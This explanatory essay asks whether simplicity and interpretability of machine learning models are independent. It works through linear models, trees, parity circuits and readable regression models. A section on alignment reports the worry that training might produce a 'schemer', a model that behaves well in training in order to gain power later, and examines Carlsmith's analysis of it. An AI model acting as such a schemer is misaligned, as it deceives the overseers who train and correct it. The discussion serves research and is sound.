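# Are simplicity and interpretability independent properties of machine learning models?

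## What the question asks, and the background it needs

People look for both simplicity and interpretability in a machine learning model, which is a program whose behaviour comes largely from patterns in data. Roughly, a model is simple when it has few adjustable numbers, few steps or a short specification. It is interpretable when a person can understand how it reaches its outputs, or at least predict them. Both words have competing definitions, and whether the two properties are independent depends a good deal on which definitions one uses.

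Most writers assume that simplicity and interpretability go together. Chen and Varoquaux's survey *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* (2024, updated with data from September 2026) states as fact that smaller, shallower models "tend to be more transparent and interpretable". Its comparison table marks small models as interpretable and large language models (the text-trained systems behind chatbots) as not interpretable. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) gives small decision trees and sparse linear models as examples of interpretable models, and says that language models with "soaring parameter counts" are not interpretable. The belief also affects research plans. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), some linguists and cognitive scientists reject the pursuit of ever larger models and want smaller, more interpretable ones.

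"Small" is relative here. Chen and Varoquaux count BERT, an early language model with 110 million adjustable numbers, as small beside one with 8 billion, which is in turn small beside GPT-4. Nobody can read 110 million numbers. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told the science magazine Nautilus that understanding AlexNet, an image classifier, would mean having some understanding of its 60 million numbers, and BERT has nearly twice as many. So the tick for interpretability can mean "less opaque than something bigger" without meaning that anyone understands the model. (An opaque model is one that a given reader does not understand even with full access to it. Secrecy is a different matter.)

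The belief is also often illustrated with a chart. In August 2016 David Gunning, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence research agency, showed one to researchers who might apply for funding from a new programme on explainable AI. His slides, Gunning (2016), *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, plot types of model by prediction accuracy and explainability. Deep learning (neural networks with many layers) is the most accurate and least explainable, and decision trees (branching lists of questions) are the most explainable and least accurate. Others drew their own versions. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, merged many of them into one order, from deep networks through ensembles (many models combined), support vector machines (an older way of separating classes) and decision trees to linear regression.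 Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, still print such a chart, though they concede in the caption that simple models compete well on simple problems.

The original graph was not based on measurements. Gunning labelled its explainability axis "notional", and Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, used the same word for the whole graph. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), called it a "fictional depiction", with no data and no units on its axes. The graph's accuracy ranking is unreliable for tabular data, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet. On such data, ensembles of trees generally beat deep networks, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Researchers writing in INSEAD Knowledge, a business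 school's publication, compared readable and black-box models on nearly 100 datasets and found that a readable model could be used without losing accuracy on almost 70 percent of them.

The chart has a worse defect for this question because it has no axis for size. It supports the claim that "small models are interpretable" only if we also assume that the model types at the readable end are small. But size is a property of a particular model, not of a type. A decision tree can have ten thousand branches, and a neural network can have a single unit. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) raised this problem in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, where they asked whether all the models in a class that researchers have declared interpretable are equally interpretable.

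### How the basic kinds of model work

A model is a fixed function that takes an input and returns a prediction. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the function, and training sets them, usually by changing them until the outputs match known cases. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) apply this definition of a model to both Newton's law of gravity and neural networks, and regard size as the main difference between them.

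Take a lender with three yes/no facts about each applicant: sufficient income, savings, and a job. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The lender approves the loan when

3 × income + 2 × savings + 1 × job ≥ 3.

An applicant reaches 3 with income alone or with savings and a job together, but not with only savings or only a job. The rule therefore approves five of the eight possible applicants: the four who have the income, and the one who has savings and a job but not the income.

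As written, the rule is a linear model, which multiplies each input by a number called a weight and adds up the results. The general form is y = a₀ + k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + kₙxₙ. The lender compares the sum with a threshold to get a yes or a no. The rule has three weights and one threshold, so its parameter count, the number of adjustable values including any that are zero, is four.

A decision tree reaches the same decisions through a sequence of checks. It first checks whether the applicant has the income, and approves the application if so. If not, it checks for savings and refuses if there are none. If there are savings, it approves applicants who have the job and refuses those who don't.

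An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, most often trees. In a random forest, each tree trains on a different sample of the data, and the forest averages their outputs or takes a majority vote. In gradient boosting, training adds trees one at a time, each fitted to the remaining errors. Three tiny trees can implement the loan rule by majority vote. The first approves anyone with the income, the second anyone with the income or savings, and the third anyone with the income or a job. Together they give the right answer for all eight applicants. Each tree is easy to read, but the decision depends on how they combine, and an ensemble used in practice may contain hundreds of much larger trees.

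Neural networks consist of units called neurons, arranged in layers. A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a fixed function, for instance one that returns 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. A single neuron with weights 3, 2 and 1 and threshold 3 is the loan rule, so the distinction between "linear model" and "neural network" is less sharp than the chart suggests. A two-layer network can also compute the rule. One neuron returns 1 when savings + job is at least 2, and a second adds income to that result and approves when the total is at least 1. The first neuron has an obvious meaning, "has both savings and a job", but most neurons in a trained network with millions of weights do not.

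The transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. Software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention computes how much weight each token should give the others, then mixes their lists into that token's list in those proportions. A small neural network then transforms each list. After many such layers, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token. The loan application would be written as a sentence ("income no, savings yes, job yes"), and a correct model would give "approve" the highest probability. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) attributes the opacity of these models to their long lists and many layers, which make it hard to see how a model reached any one prediction.

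Five different mechanisms can produce the same eight decisions. Someone with the list of those decisions knows what the linear rule, the tree, the ensemble and the small network will do in every case, without looking inside any of them. For the transformer, the list covers only eight of the sentences a person might type.

### Four things "independent" could mean

*Definitional independence* holds when neither notion appears in the definition of the other. Some writers define the terms in ways that rule it out. Gambhir and colleagues liken interpretability to description length, the number of bits needed to specify something in a stated language, and hold that a highly complex model is "by definition" uninterpretable. Simulatability, one of the standard senses of interpretability, requires that a person can work through the whole model by hand in reasonable time, so it limits the model's size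 by definition. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) complained of a prevailing opinion that simple models are "tautologically" more interpretable. In a footnote, they describe the circular reasoning that a model is interpretable because it is simple, and simple because it is easy to understand. No experiment could count against this belief unless the two notions had separate definitions, such as parameter count for simplicity and a person's success at predicting the model's outputs for interpretability.

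Defining simplicity and interpretability separately does not by itself show that they are independent. An equilateral triangle has equal sides and an equiangular triangle has equal angles. These definitions differ, but every triangle that meets one also meets the other.

*Logical independence* is the claim that neither property guarantees the other. It requires that all four combinations exist: simple and interpretable, simple and opaque, complex and interpretable, complex and opaque. One real example of each is enough, however rare or contrived. Some people who hold the common belief think simplicity is sufficient for interpretability, which rules out simple opaque models. Others think it is necessary, which rules out complex interpretable models. Nautilus reported that a panel at a 2016 workshop on human interpretability came to the view that simplicity was necessary but could not agree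 on how to define it. The proposed definitions included the fewest input features, the sharpest distinctions and the smallest program.

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish interpretability, which concerns a model's structure, from explainability, which concerns the link between that structure and scientific knowledge. A model can be both, neither, or interpretable but not explainable. In general, it can't be explainable but not interpretable, because a physicist must identify what some part of the model does before relating it to physics. Explainability therefore generally depends on interpretability, even though the two are defined separately.

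Simplicity and interpretability are *statistically independent* if, among the models people actually build, knowing that a model is simple doesn't change the odds that it is interpretable. Suppose there are 50 simple models, of which 45 are interpretable, and 50 complex models, of which 5 are interpretable. The two properties are logically independent, because all four combinations exist. But they are not statistically independent, because a simple model has a 90 percent chance of being interpretable and a complex one has a 10 percent chance, which gives a correlation of 0.8. A single simple but opaque model therefore disproves the claim that simplicity guarantees interpretability, but it doesn't show that the two are uncorrelated.

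Measurements of such correlations depend heavily on the range of models tested. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, tested 11 image classifiers with between 6.9 million and 302.8 million parameters. They applied five post-hoc explanation methods, which are separate procedures for explaining a model's outputs after training, and measured how well the image regions each method highlighted matched regions that people had marked as relevant. In most comparisons, more parameters brought no improvement, and smaller models often did as well or better. This is evidence against a steady relation between parameter count and this measure within this range. However, all 11 models are far too large for anyone to read, so there could still be a strong correlation across a range that starts at four parameters. A match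 with the marked regions also does not show that a person understands the model.

*Causal independence* is the claim that changing one property does not change the other. The loan rule shows that this can hold for some changes. Adding ten irrelevant inputs, each with weight zero, raises the parameter count from 4 to 14, but a reader can cross out the new terms. Renaming the inputs to x₁, x₂ and x₃, with all four numbers unchanged, leaves the model just as simple, but a loan officer can no longer tell applicants why they were refused. Mumuni and Mumuni make the general point that a linear model's interpretability depends on whether its inputs mean anything to people, as well as on its size.

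The weights matter too. Changing them from 3, 2 and 1 to 2, 1 and 1, and lowering the threshold to 2, leaves the parameter count and all eight decisions the same. But a reader can easily see from the new weights that savings and a job count equally, whereas a reader of the old weights might think that savings count double.

Simplicity and interpretability could be correlated across real models even if simplifying a model did not make it more interpretable. Suppose that small models mostly work on tables with named columns and large ones on raw pixels or text. Small models would then be easier to understand on average because of their inputs, and shrinking an image classifier would still leave it with unnamed pixels as inputs. Inputs can also make a small model harder to understand. Zachary Lipton observed in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that linear models often need heavily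 engineered inputs to match deep networks, and that they then lose the advantage of having parts a person can understand one by one. The difference between correlation and causation matters to an overseer, meaning anyone charged with checking, correcting or answering for a system. An overseer who picks the smaller of two existing models in the hope of understanding it better is relying on the correlation, while one who compresses a model already in use for the same reason is relying on the causal claim.

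Logical independence is the easiest of the four claims to check, because checking it means finding examples. Each example needs a stated measure of simplicity and a stated sense of interpretability, because a model can move to a different row of the table below when the measure changes. For example, among the classifiers that Cedro and Chlebus tested, DenseNet-121 has fewer parameters than ResNet-18 (6.9 million against 11.2 million) but is much deeper (121 layers against 18). Hardly anyone doubts that the first and last rows contain models, but people dispute whether the middle two do.

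| Combination | What would follow if no such model existed | Models that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple and interpretable | Every simple model would be opaque | |
| Simple and opaque | Simplicity would guarantee interpretability | |
| Complex and interpretable | Interpretability would require simplicity | |
| Complex and opaque | Every complex model would be interpretable | |

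## What it means for a model to be simple

Measures of simplicity often disagree, as they do for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, because people use "simple" for at least seven different quantities. Some are properties of the model as written, and others are properties of the function it computes, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs regardless of the steps in between. One is a property of the procedure that produced the model.

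### Size and steps

Parameter count measures how many numbers a model stores, including zeros that do nothing. A network with a million weights, all but 1,000 of them zero, has 500 times the parameter count of a network with 2,000 weights, none of them zero, but only half as many nonzero parameters. Researchers call a high share of zeros weight sparsity. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) removes every neuron whose incoming weights are all zero and gets a smaller network that computes the same function.

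For trees and rule lists, researchers count leaves, nodes or rules. Even a single family of models can have two competing measures of simplicity. Trees, for example, can also be measured by depth, and a tree with ten leaves may be four checks deep or nine.

The number of computing steps needed for one prediction can grow without any new parameters. A looped transformer passes its data through the same layer repeatedly, and a language model that writes out its reasoning before answering reuses all its weights for every token. A small looped network can therefore take more steps than a large one that runs each layer once.

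### Ten bits and an odd number of ones

Suppose a model must compute the parity of ten bits, returning 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The operation XOR takes two bits and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The model can compute parity by applying XOR to the first two bits, then to the result and the third bit, and so on through the tenth, which takes nine operations. For the input 1011001010, the nine results are 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The last result is the answer, and it is correct because the input contains five ones.

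A decision tree that checks one bit at a time needs 1,024 leaves to compute the parity of ten bits. Lovász and Young give a short proof in *Lecture Notes on Evasiveness of Graph Properties*. Suppose some path reached a leaf with one bit still unchecked. Flipping that bit would change the parity, but the input would reach the same leaf and get the same answer, so the tree would be wrong on one of the two inputs. Every path must therefore check all ten bits, and ten two-way splits produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves.

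Smaller trees are much less accurate. *A Strong Direct Sum Theorem for Distributional Query Complexity* (2024) points out that any leaf reached before the tree has checked every bit is wrong for half the inputs that reach it. A tree that never checks more than nine bits is therefore no more accurate than random guessing. A tree with 513 leaves that guesses when the first bit is 0 and checks every bit otherwise is right on 75 percent of inputs.

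Banning XOR, which is exactly the operation that parity needs, would make the comparison less favorable to the circuit, but it would not help the tree much. If NOTs are free, one XOR takes three AND and OR gates, as in (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x), so the nine XORs in ten-bit parity take 27 gates. *Lower Bounds for the Size of Nondeterministic Circuits* (2015) sets out Schnorr's theorem that no smaller arrangement exists. This is because fixing one well-chosen bit makes at least three gates redundant and leaves a parity problem with one bit fewer. *Simple Circuit Extensions for XOR in PTIME* (2025) adds that every smallest arrangement splits into blocks that each compute one XOR, which means nine such blocks for ten-bit parity.

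The tree is large because its branches never rejoin, so inputs that are "odd so far" stay on separate branches. Decision diagrams are trees whose branches may merge. According to *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011), decision diagrams for parity grow in proportion to the number of bits, while lists of if-then rules grow exponentially. For ten bits, the diagram needs 19 checks, one for the first bit and two for each later bit (one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far"). The rule list needs 512 rules, one for each odd input. The tree shrinks even more if a single check can cover several bits. *On the parity complexity measures of Boolean functions* (2010) studies trees that can check the parity of any group of bits in one step, and such a tree needs only one check.

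A small neural network can also tell whether the number of ones among ten bits is odd. It has ten hidden neurons, where neuron k returns 1 if at least k of the bits are 1, and an output neuron that adds their results with weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on. Five ones give 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and four give 0. The network has 121 parameters, including its thresholds.

| Way of computing ten-bit parity | Size | Work for one input |
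|---|---|---|
| Chain of XORs | 9 operations | 9 operations |
| AND and OR gates, NOTs free | 27 gates | 27 gates |
| Decision tree | 1,024 leaves | 10 checks |
| Decision diagram | 19 checks | 10 checks |
| List of if-then rules | 512 rules | up to 512 rules |
| Tree that may ask for a parity | 2 leaves | 1 question |
| Two-layer network | 121 parameters | 11 neurons |

The decision tree is more than a hundred times as complex as the chain of XORs if complexity is measured by size, but nearly equal to it if complexity is measured by number of steps.

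### Description length and the choice of language

Some researchers equate understanding something with finding a short description of it. The best-known measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string or computes a given function.

Description length can disagree with parameter count in either direction. A new network with a billion random weights has a short description if software generated the weights from a seed, because the layout, the generator and the seed are enough to rebuild it. The family of curves sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but specifying one of its curves can take a long description. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) use this family in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* to show that parameter count doesn't always reflect how flexibly a family can fit data. For any number of suitably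 placed points, and any yes/no labels on them, some α puts the curve above zero at every yes and below zero at every no. Since 1,000 points allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, writing down the right α will usually take about 1,000 bits.

Description length also differs from the number of nonzero parameters, because the positions of those parameters carry information. Specifying one position among a million takes about 20 bits, while the value of a nonzero weight takes one bit if weights can only be −1, 0 or 1. Musat's main theorem builds on this to relate a function's Kolmogorov complexity, K, to the smallest weight norm (a measure of the total size of the weights) with which a looped transformer can compute the function at a fixed weight precision. For complex functions that norm, in suitable units, approaches K / log₂ K, where the logarithm comes entirely from the positions of the nonzero weights.

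How simple a model is depends on the language used to describe it. Parity takes one word in a language that has a command for it, and more in a language that doesn't. Between general-purpose languages, the difference in length is at most a constant, because any of them can run another's programs through an interpreter whose length does not depend on the program. That constant matters little for very long descriptions, but if the interpreter takes 10,000 bits, two languages can easily rank a pair of 500-bit models in opposite orders. Musat concedes that one could choose a language to fit any notion of simplicity on finite data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no fact about which models are simple is independent of the encoding. Decision trees are not a general-purpose language, so the constant limit does not apply to them, and the extra length they need for parity doubles with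 every added input bit.

Kolmogorov complexity is also impossible to compute in general, because no method can always tell whether a shorter candidate program will ever finish. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as how much a compression algorithm shrinks the list of a function's outputs.

### The function, and how training found it

Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, so *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) proposes measuring the function directly. The method fits a polynomial to the network's outputs and treats a higher degree as more complex. For functions of bits, a common measure is sensitivity, the number of bits that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. The loan rule scores 1.25 out of a possible 3. Parity is one of the simplest functions by description length, but it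 is as complex as possible by sensitivity because flipping any bit changes the output. It also has the highest possible degree, since its polynomial needs a term that multiplies all the inputs together.

Simplicity can also describe the training procedure, and simpler models often need more complicated training. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those which explicitly optimise for sparse structure take significantly longer to train. One of them searches for a provably optimal small decision tree, whereas the standard method builds a tree one split at a time. Conversely, nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the answers of the most similar past cases, needs almost no training, but its model is the entire dataset.

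### Why a very large network can compute a simple function

A network with more parameters than data points can usually fit its training data in a vast number of ways, most of them useless on new data. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers replaced the labels in an image dataset with random ones, and standard networks still fitted them almost perfectly. The same networks do well on new images when the labels are real. This counts against the idea that training avoids the useless fits because it can reach only simple functions.

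The current explanation is that the networks can compute complex functions but are far more likely to learn simple ones, a tendency researchers call simplicity bias. This is because many parameter settings can produce the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. The loan rule's two sets of weights, for example, produce identical decisions, as do countless other settings. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) reports evidence that a function's share of the settings falls exponentially as its description gets longer.

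Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, examined this in a system small enough to analyse. The network had ten layers of 40 neurons and well over 10,000 parameters, but there were only 128 possible inputs, each seven bits long. They trained it on 64 inputs and tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the rest. The network did much better than chance when the target function was simple, as measured by compression, but poorly when it was very complex.

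This is more than a correlation, because they could change the bias. Drawing the initial weights from a wider range weakened it, and the network then did markedly worse on simple targets, although it still fitted the training data. Even in the weakened network, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so the complex functions were still more likely in total. In the ordinary network, the bias and the growing number of functions nearly cancelled out. Training may add its own bias towards simplicity. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which networks learned functions of increasing complexity, starting with a linear one.

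The bias does not favour every kind of simplicity, however. Transformers can represent parity but fail to learn it in practice. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random initial weights will almost surely not compute any function that has too few insensitive inputs, meaning inputs where no single bit flip changes the output. Parity has no insensitive inputs, and neither does the function that copies the first bit, even though that function has a short description and an average sensitivity of only 1. The majority function (are more than half the bits 1?) has a higher average sensitivity but plenty of insensitive inputs, and transformers learn it reliably. Average sensitivity is therefore only an approximate guide to which functions transformers learn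 easily.

The bias can also lead transformers to learn the wrong function. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained transformers on inputs with some bits flipped at random, but with labels computed from the original inputs. For randomly chosen functions of a few bits, the transformers predicted the labels of corrupted inputs almost as well as possible, but typically failed to learn the true function. The best predictor for corrupted inputs is often less sensitive than the true function, and training tended to produce that predictor instead.

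Sterkenburg and colleagues object to a different step, the inference that a simple model will be accurate on new data. Classical statistics has theorems that support this inference, but they concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, meaning how few patterns its members can fit between them. A class of two enormous, intricate networks is simple in this sense, because learning only has to choose between two options. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for individual models, and they argue that appeals to simplicity rely on a hidden, unproved assumption about the world or the data. This seems right as a criticism of using simplicity to explain accuracy, but it doesn't affect the narrower finding that a network with thousands of spare parameters can, and often does, compute a function with a short description.

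### Counting within a family and across families

Researchers who need a number for simplicity count the parts of a model. In *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023) list the usual choices as leaves for trees and nonzero coefficients for regression. They add that these counts are useful only for comparing models within a family. A regression can't have more coefficients than there are features, but a tree can keep adding leaves as it gets deeper, so the counts can't be used to tell whether eight coefficients are simpler than eight leaves. Billa and colleagues also use sparsity and tree size, and they decline to compare interpretability across families.

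Jo and colleagues propose a measure they call decision complexity, the minimum number of parameters a trained model needs to make a prediction. They count every node in a tree or forest, the features plus a constant in a regression, the connections in a neural network, and the stored cases in nearest-neighbour prediction. The loan rule has a decision complexity of 4 as a linear model, 7 as a tree, 13 as three voting trees, 4 as a two-layer network, and 8 as a nearest-neighbour model that stores all eight possible applicants.

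This gives one scale, but its units differ. A tree node is a yes/no check, a connection is a multiplication, and a stored case requires a comparison across every feature. For a tree, the measure also counts nodes that a given prediction does not use, so the parity tree scores 2,047 although any one input passes through only eleven nodes. Jo and colleagues present the measure as capturing only part of simulatability, and it is probably best used that way.

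### Vagueness in arguments about alignment

How people define simplicity matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One worry is that training might produce a "schemer", a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Some people argue that training favours simple models and that schemers can have simpler goals than other models. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in a report on scheming that such discussions are "often problematically vague" about what simplicity is and how training selects for it.

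Carlsmith separates three meanings of simplicity. "Re-writing simplicity" is the length of the code needed to restate the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, so it is a kind of description length. "Parameter simplicity" is the number of parameters the network uses for that algorithm. "Trivial simplicity" is high prior probability, as when "the murderer is a man" counts as simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". If simple only means probable, the claim that simple models are more probable is true by definition. Mingard and colleagues avoid this problem because they measured complexity by compression, independently of probability.

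The size of a simpler goal's supposed advantage depends on what "simple" means. Suppose a trillion-parameter model spends 1 percent of its parameters on 10,000 concepts like honesty. Each concept takes about a million parameters, so a goal that avoided one would save a millionth of the model. But a capable model will need the concept anyway to understand the world. The goal then only has to point to the stored concept, and picking one out of 2⁵⁰ concepts takes at most 50 bits on average. Carlsmith offers these as rough estimates and concludes that the differences in simplicity between goals may be quite small.

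### Which notions depend on a reader

A program can count parameters, nonzero parameters, leaves and steps, and the totals are the same for a novice and an expert, though they depend on how the model is written and what counts as one step. The resources needed for training don't depend on the reader either. Description length depends on the language used, and sensitivity depends on how the inputs are encoded. For example, recoding the ten bits so that one new bit holds the parity of the old ones turns parity into a function that copies that bit, which lowers its sensitivity from 10 to 1. Once the language and encoding are fixed, everyone gets the same answer.

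Simplicity depends on the reader when it is measured in the language a particular person knows. Someone who has learned XOR can take in ten-bit parity as a single idea, while someone who thinks only in yes/no checks on single bits needs a decision tree with 1,024 leaves. Trivial simplicity depends on a person when the probabilities are that person's beliefs, as a detective's are, but not when they measure how often random weights produce a function. A concept's simplicity can also depend on who holds it. Carlsmith suggests that "threat" seems simpler to people than "hydrogen" because threats mattered far more in human evolution.

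## What it means for a model to be interpretable

Researchers disagree about interpretability at least as much as about simplicity. Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many papers call models interpretable without saying what they mean. He distinguished four possible meanings. A person may be able to work through a whole model (simulatability), make sense of each of its parts (decomposability) or understand the procedure that trained it (algorithmic transparency), or may have only a post-hoc explanation.

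### Lipton's four senses

Working through a decision tree by hand in reasonable time can mean tracing one prediction or going through the whole tree. These can take very different amounts of time, because a tree's size can grow much faster than the number of checks on any one path. A balanced tree with a million leaves needs only about 20 checks per prediction, so a person can trace one prediction but can't go through the whole tree. What counts as reasonable time is also subjective, though Lipton thought that human limits kept the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude.

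He concluded that no type of model is interpretable in itself. A deep tree, an unwieldy list of rules or a linear model with very many inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. For ten-bit parity, for example, a patient person could work through the two-layer network's 11 neurons in a few minutes, but not the tree's 1,024 leaves.

A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when a node in a decision tree stands for "diastolic blood pressure over 150". But people can misread these meanings. For example, if a linear model of flu risk has a positive weight on vaccination, a reader could wrongly conclude that vaccines cause flu. The weight may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because the people most at risk are also the most likely to get vaccinated.

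Algorithmic transparency concerns training. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model leads to a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but in 2016 Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks. This is compatible with the claim in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) that researchers "undeniably understand" the code that trains a network. Fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students learn how those lines work, but a person can know what every line of a training program does without being able to predict what network it will produce.

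Post-hoc explanations, such as written reasons, highlighted regions of an image and lists of similar past cases, can be useful without revealing how a model works. Lipton thought people are interpretable only in this sense, since someone may reach a decision by one process and explain it by another. A model's post-hoc explanation may likewise be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the model computes. Lipton compared methods tuned to please their audience with university admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguises discrimination. Rudin argued for using readable models in high-stakes decisions partly because post-hoc explanations may be unfaithful.

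These senses can rank the same two models differently. A linear model is more algorithmically transparent than a deep network, but it may be less decomposable if its inputs are heavily engineered. Lipton therefore asked that anyone making a claim about interpretability define the term first.

### What a model does and how it does it

In *ML interpretability*, the philosopher Tim Räz (2024) uses the term functional interpretability for a person's grasp of which outputs a model gives across its inputs, regardless of what happens inside it. None of Lipton's senses is quite the same as this. Functional interpretability covers the whole function, whereas most post-hoc methods explain one prediction at a time. Räz uses the philosopher Carlos Zednik's distinction between what a system does, how it does it, and why, where "why" concerns how the system's behaviour relates to the world.

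A person can know what a program does without knowing how it works, or the reverse. Someone who knows that a program calculates factorials knows what it will return, but may not know which steps it takes. *An Analogy for Interpretability*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes the opposite case, a short program that would play perfect chess, given enough computing power, by listing every possible continuation of the game and working backwards from the final positions. Almost anyone can understand this method. But chess allows 20 first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 sequences of three, and the numbers keep growing, so nobody can say in general which move the program would choose. Räz holds that knowing what a model does is necessary but not sufficient for understanding it, so by his standard nobody fully understands this program.

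Understanding a model is also different from using it to understand the world. Lipton describes a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The pattern was real, but it arose because those patients received more aggressive treatment. Someone could understand this model perfectly and still draw a dangerous conclusion about asthma. As Beisbart and Räz (2022) report in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that people can also learn about the world from a model they barely understand. She thinks a neural network that identifies melanoma, for example, can improve scientists' understanding of the disease if they have good evidence about how the model relates to the disease. Räz has disputed this elsewhere, but his study of interpretability deals only with understanding the model itself.

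A claim about interpretability can also be ambiguous if it doesn't separate what an explanation explains from what it uses to do so. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, suggests stating both. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want only the decision explained, not the model's inner workings, but a good explanation of the decision might still have to draw on the model's weights or training.

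### Four readable models

Räz starts from four kinds of model that researchers generally consider readable and asks what makes them so. All four predict a number. Suppose they predict a flat's monthly rent from its size in square metres and its distance from the city centre in kilometres.

A linear model might be

rent = 400 + 10 × size − 20 × distance.

In the linear model, an extra square metre adds 10 to the rent of every flat, whatever its size or location. Someone who knows how a linear model behaves at one point therefore knows how it behaves everywhere. Räz describes this as grasping the function from the bottom up, through its form. A reader can also picture a linear function of two inputs as a flat plane above a map of those inputs, but can't do this with ten inputs.

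A small tree might predict 600 for flats under 40 square metres, 900 for larger flats more than 5 kilometres out, and 1,200 for larger flats closer in. The prediction is constant within each region and jumps at the borders, so the reader can't infer one region's value from another's. The reader has to start at the top, learn how the tree divides up the inputs, and then look up the value for each region. This works only for small trees, because a tree that can grow without limit can fit any finite dataset perfectly, however intricate. But a small tree is readable even when the dataset has hundreds of inputs, because the reader can ignore the ones the tree doesn't use.

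Räz looked for a mathematical property that makes both kinds of model readable and found none. Small trees are generally not linear, smooth, continuous or monotone (always rising or always falling with an input). The only functions in both families are constants, which give the same prediction for every flat.

Generalized additive models, or GAMs, extend linear models by replacing each weight with a curve:

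f(X) = α + f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … + fₙ(Xₙ).

Rent might fall steeply over the first 3 kilometres from the centre and then level off. Because the model is still a sum, moving a flat from 1 to 2 kilometres out changes the predicted rent by the same amount whatever the flat's size. A reader can therefore plot and study each curve separately. Training also handles the curves one at a time, fitting each while holding the others fixed and repeating the cycle until the curves stop changing.

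Multivariate adaptive regression splines, or MARS, use hinges, which are functions that stay at zero on one side of a point called a knot and rise in a straight line on the other. Unlike GAMs, MARS can multiply hinges for different inputs. An example is

rent = 500 + 10 × (size − 40)₊ + 2 × (size − 40)₊ × (5 − distance)₊,

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A flat of 60 square metres, 3 kilometres out, costs 500 + 200 + 80 = 780. To read a MARS model, one groups its terms by the number of inputs they contain. Terms with one input make a line chart, and terms with two make a surface. Beyond that, a reader can see which inputs act together but can't easily plot how.

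Training a MARS model starts by adding hinges in pairs, each time choosing the pair that most reduces the error. It then removes terms one by one and selects one of the resulting models using a score that balances accuracy against simplicity. The score measures complexity by combining the number of terms, as for a linear model, with the number of knots, which correspond to the splits in a tree. A model with r terms and K knots has complexity r + cK, where c is the weight given to each knot. If c is 1, a model with 7 terms and 3 knots has a complexity of 10, and one with 5 terms and 4 knots has a complexity of 9. If c is 3, their complexities are 16 and 17, so the second model is now the more complex one. Räz regards the balance between the two measures as a pragmatic choice with no theoretical justification.

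### Four dimensions and no single score

Räz draws four dimensions of interpretability from these cases. Interpretability falls as the number of inputs grows, as the model gets larger, as the effects of single inputs become less linear, and as inputs interact in larger groups or more complicated ways. The inclusion of size partly supports the common belief, since a smaller model is easier to grasp, other things being equal. Deep networks usually do badly on all four dimensions.

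Other things are often not equal, however. GAMs allow almost any curve but no interactions, while MARS allows interactions but builds them from simple pieces, and Räz sees no general answer as to which is more interpretable. Nor can models be ranked by their interactions alone, with a cutoff at two inputs because larger interactions can't be plotted. A tree only four checks deep can involve a four-way interaction and still be readable, because the interaction is a chain of yes/no checks. One could give each dimension a weight and add them up, but the weights would be as much a matter of choice as the penalty for each knot in MARS.

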